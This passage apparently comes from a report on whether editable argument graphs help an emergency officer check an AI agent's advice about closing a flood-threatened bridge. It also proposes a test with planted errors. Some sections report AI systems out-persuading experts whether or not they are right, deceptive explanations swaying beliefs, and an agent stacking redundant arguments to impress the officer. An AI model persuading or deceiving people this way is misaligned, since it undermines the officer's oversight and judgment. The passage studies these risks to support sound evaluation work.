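*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail because showing how an AI reasoned isn't enough. An explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and the paper argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. If this is right, a structured argument will help the officer only if she can check it with less effort than it would take to work out the answer herself.

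The recent experiments fit this theory fairly well. Graphs helped with verbal puzzles, where people could check each step against the question, but did harm with visual ones, where the graph was separate from the figures. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, an explanation could point to a student's study hours, but people couldn't use it to find out whether the student had passed. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

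For the bridge, the cost of checking depends on the part of the argument.

| Part of the argument | How the officer could check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge missed its last service. | Open the maintenance log. | Seconds |
| The labels follow from the entries. | Rely on the solver, or repeat the calculation on paper. | Minutes at most |
| A high reading normally means a flood (r1). | Compare old readings with records of floods. | Hours, if the records exist |
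| The danger of a flood outweighs the ambulance route. | No factual check; she has to judge. | Depends on the case |
| The knowledge base contains every important exception. | No complete check exists. | Unlimited |

Structured argumentation makes the calculation much easier to check. It also makes isolated facts easier to check if each links to its source. It helps little with checking a general rule like r1, and it does not help with checking whether anything has been left out. The objection is therefore right that the officer cannot verify "close the bridge" just by seeing the argument for it.

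But she can sometimes benefit from an argument without verifying the answer. One false premise, or one exception that applies tonight, is enough to show that the argument fails, and she may already know of one. If she has read the maintenance log, r1 will stand out as soon as she sees it, even though she can't predict the river. An argument can also show her that she and the agent agree on the facts but rank the risks differently. She still won't know whether the river will flood, but either discovery gives her a reason to distrust the advice or change the ranking. Fok and Weld's theory seems too narrow for decisions where the person has information or authority that the agent lacks.

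### When a well-formed argument is wrong

Suppose the agent enters that the gauge passed its service when the service was actually missed. The solver correctly finds no exception to r1 and, with the ambulance rule ranked lowest, accepts closing the bridge. An officer who checks only the steps will find no error, and the orderly presentation may make her more confident in the false premise.

Language models are also very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

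The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could produce quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that including many facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener, although another study found a clear benefit from tailoring.

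Hackenburg and colleagues measured success by whether the AI changed people's minds, which it can do whether or not it is right. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

This is a particular concern for structured argumentation because an argument graph can hold a lot of information. If the agent adds ten arguments for a flood that all depend on the same gauge, the solver will reject all ten once somebody adds r4, but by then their number may have impressed the officer. The tool could reduce this risk by showing each shared premise once, with the arguments that depend on it. It could also start with the few entries that determine the label and show the strongest objection beside them.

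One advantage of a structured argument over a persuasive conversation is that correcting a false entry in the knowledge base updates every conclusion that depended on it. In a chat, an agent that loses one point can move on to the next, and the officer may not notice how much the case has weakened. But this updating protects her only if she checks the entry, and people in the fact-checking study checked less when they had an explanation. A fair test of structured argumentation therefore has to include well-formed arguments that are wrong.

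### A test for a prospective user

An emergency service could find out whether editable arguments help its own officers by comparing four conditions:

- Person alone: the officer decides from the documents.
- Bare recommendation: she also sees the agent's advice.
- Recommendation with text: she also sees the agent's reasons in ordinary prose.
- Editable argument: she sees the same reasons as entries that she can change, and a solver recomputes the result.

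The last two conditions must contain the same information, or the test will compare what officers know rather than how they use it. Wang and colleagues did this by generating the text and the graph from one source. A service with enough officers could add a condition in which they can read the argument but not edit it, which would separate the effects of layout and editing.

The service should plant errors in some of the agent's arguments, of the kinds it expects in practice.

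| Planted error | At the bridge | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The agent enters that the gauge had its service. | Check the log and deny the fact. |
| Missing exception | The agent records the missed service but leaves out r4. | Add r4. |
| Wrong translation | "Don't trust that gauge" becomes "the gauge does not read above the alert level". | Replace the entry. |
| Missing option | Nobody has entered the plan to station a crew on the far side. | Add the option and its rules. |

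Each error should also make the agent's advice wrong. Otherwise, an officer who misses the error could still get the case right. For example, an agent that leaves out r4 will recommend closing the bridge, which may be the right decision anyway because of the remaining risk of a flood.

The test could proceed as follows:

1. Write 24 cases and have experienced officers who won't take part agree on the best decision in each. Plant errors in eight.
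2. Train everyone on the tool, including how to edit an argument. Tell them that the agent makes mistakes, but not how often.
3. Give each officer six cases in every condition, two of them with planted errors. Rotate the cases so that each appears in all four conditions for different officers.
4. Set a realistic time limit, and start the clock when the officer opens the case, so that it includes reading and editing.
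5. Record the decision, the time, a rating of mental effort, the documents she opened and every change she made.
6. Calculate overall accuracy, how often she followed correct advice and how often she replaced wrong advice with the right decision. Count the planted errors she found and any new ones she introduced.
7. Score the agent's advice on its own too, since an officer with the tool may do better than an officer without it and still do worse than the agent.

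Asking officers for their own answer before they see the advice would show whether the advice changed their minds. But Ma and colleagues note that techniques like this reduce people's reliance on AI and can make them ignore good advice. The service should therefore ask for a first answer in all three conditions with advice or in none of them.

The judges in the first step should assess the decision by what the officer could have known. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI was a sensible policy. If the chance of a flood is 20 per cent and closing the bridge has the lower expected loss, an officer who closes it has decided well even if the river doesn't flood.

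A small test can miss a useful effect. Suppose officers catch half of the planted errors with text and 70 per cent with the editable argument. By the usual formula, a service would need about 93 decisions with planted errors in each of these conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At two per officer, that means roughly 47 officers, so several services might have to run the test together.

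The service should also adjust the results for how often its agent is wrong in normal use, because a good agent would make far fewer errors than the test contains. Suppose officers catch fewer errors with text than with the editable argument, but follow correct advice slightly more often, 90 per cent of the time compared with 88. If a third of the advice is wrong, as in the test, officers decide correctly in 82 per cent of cases with the editable argument and 77 per cent with text. If only 5 per cent is wrong, text is slightly ahead, at 88 per cent compared with 87. The two formats give equal results when the agent is wrong in one case out of eleven. Even with a more reliable agent, a service might choose the editable argument if the extra errors officers catch with it are the ones that would leave a bridge open in a flood.
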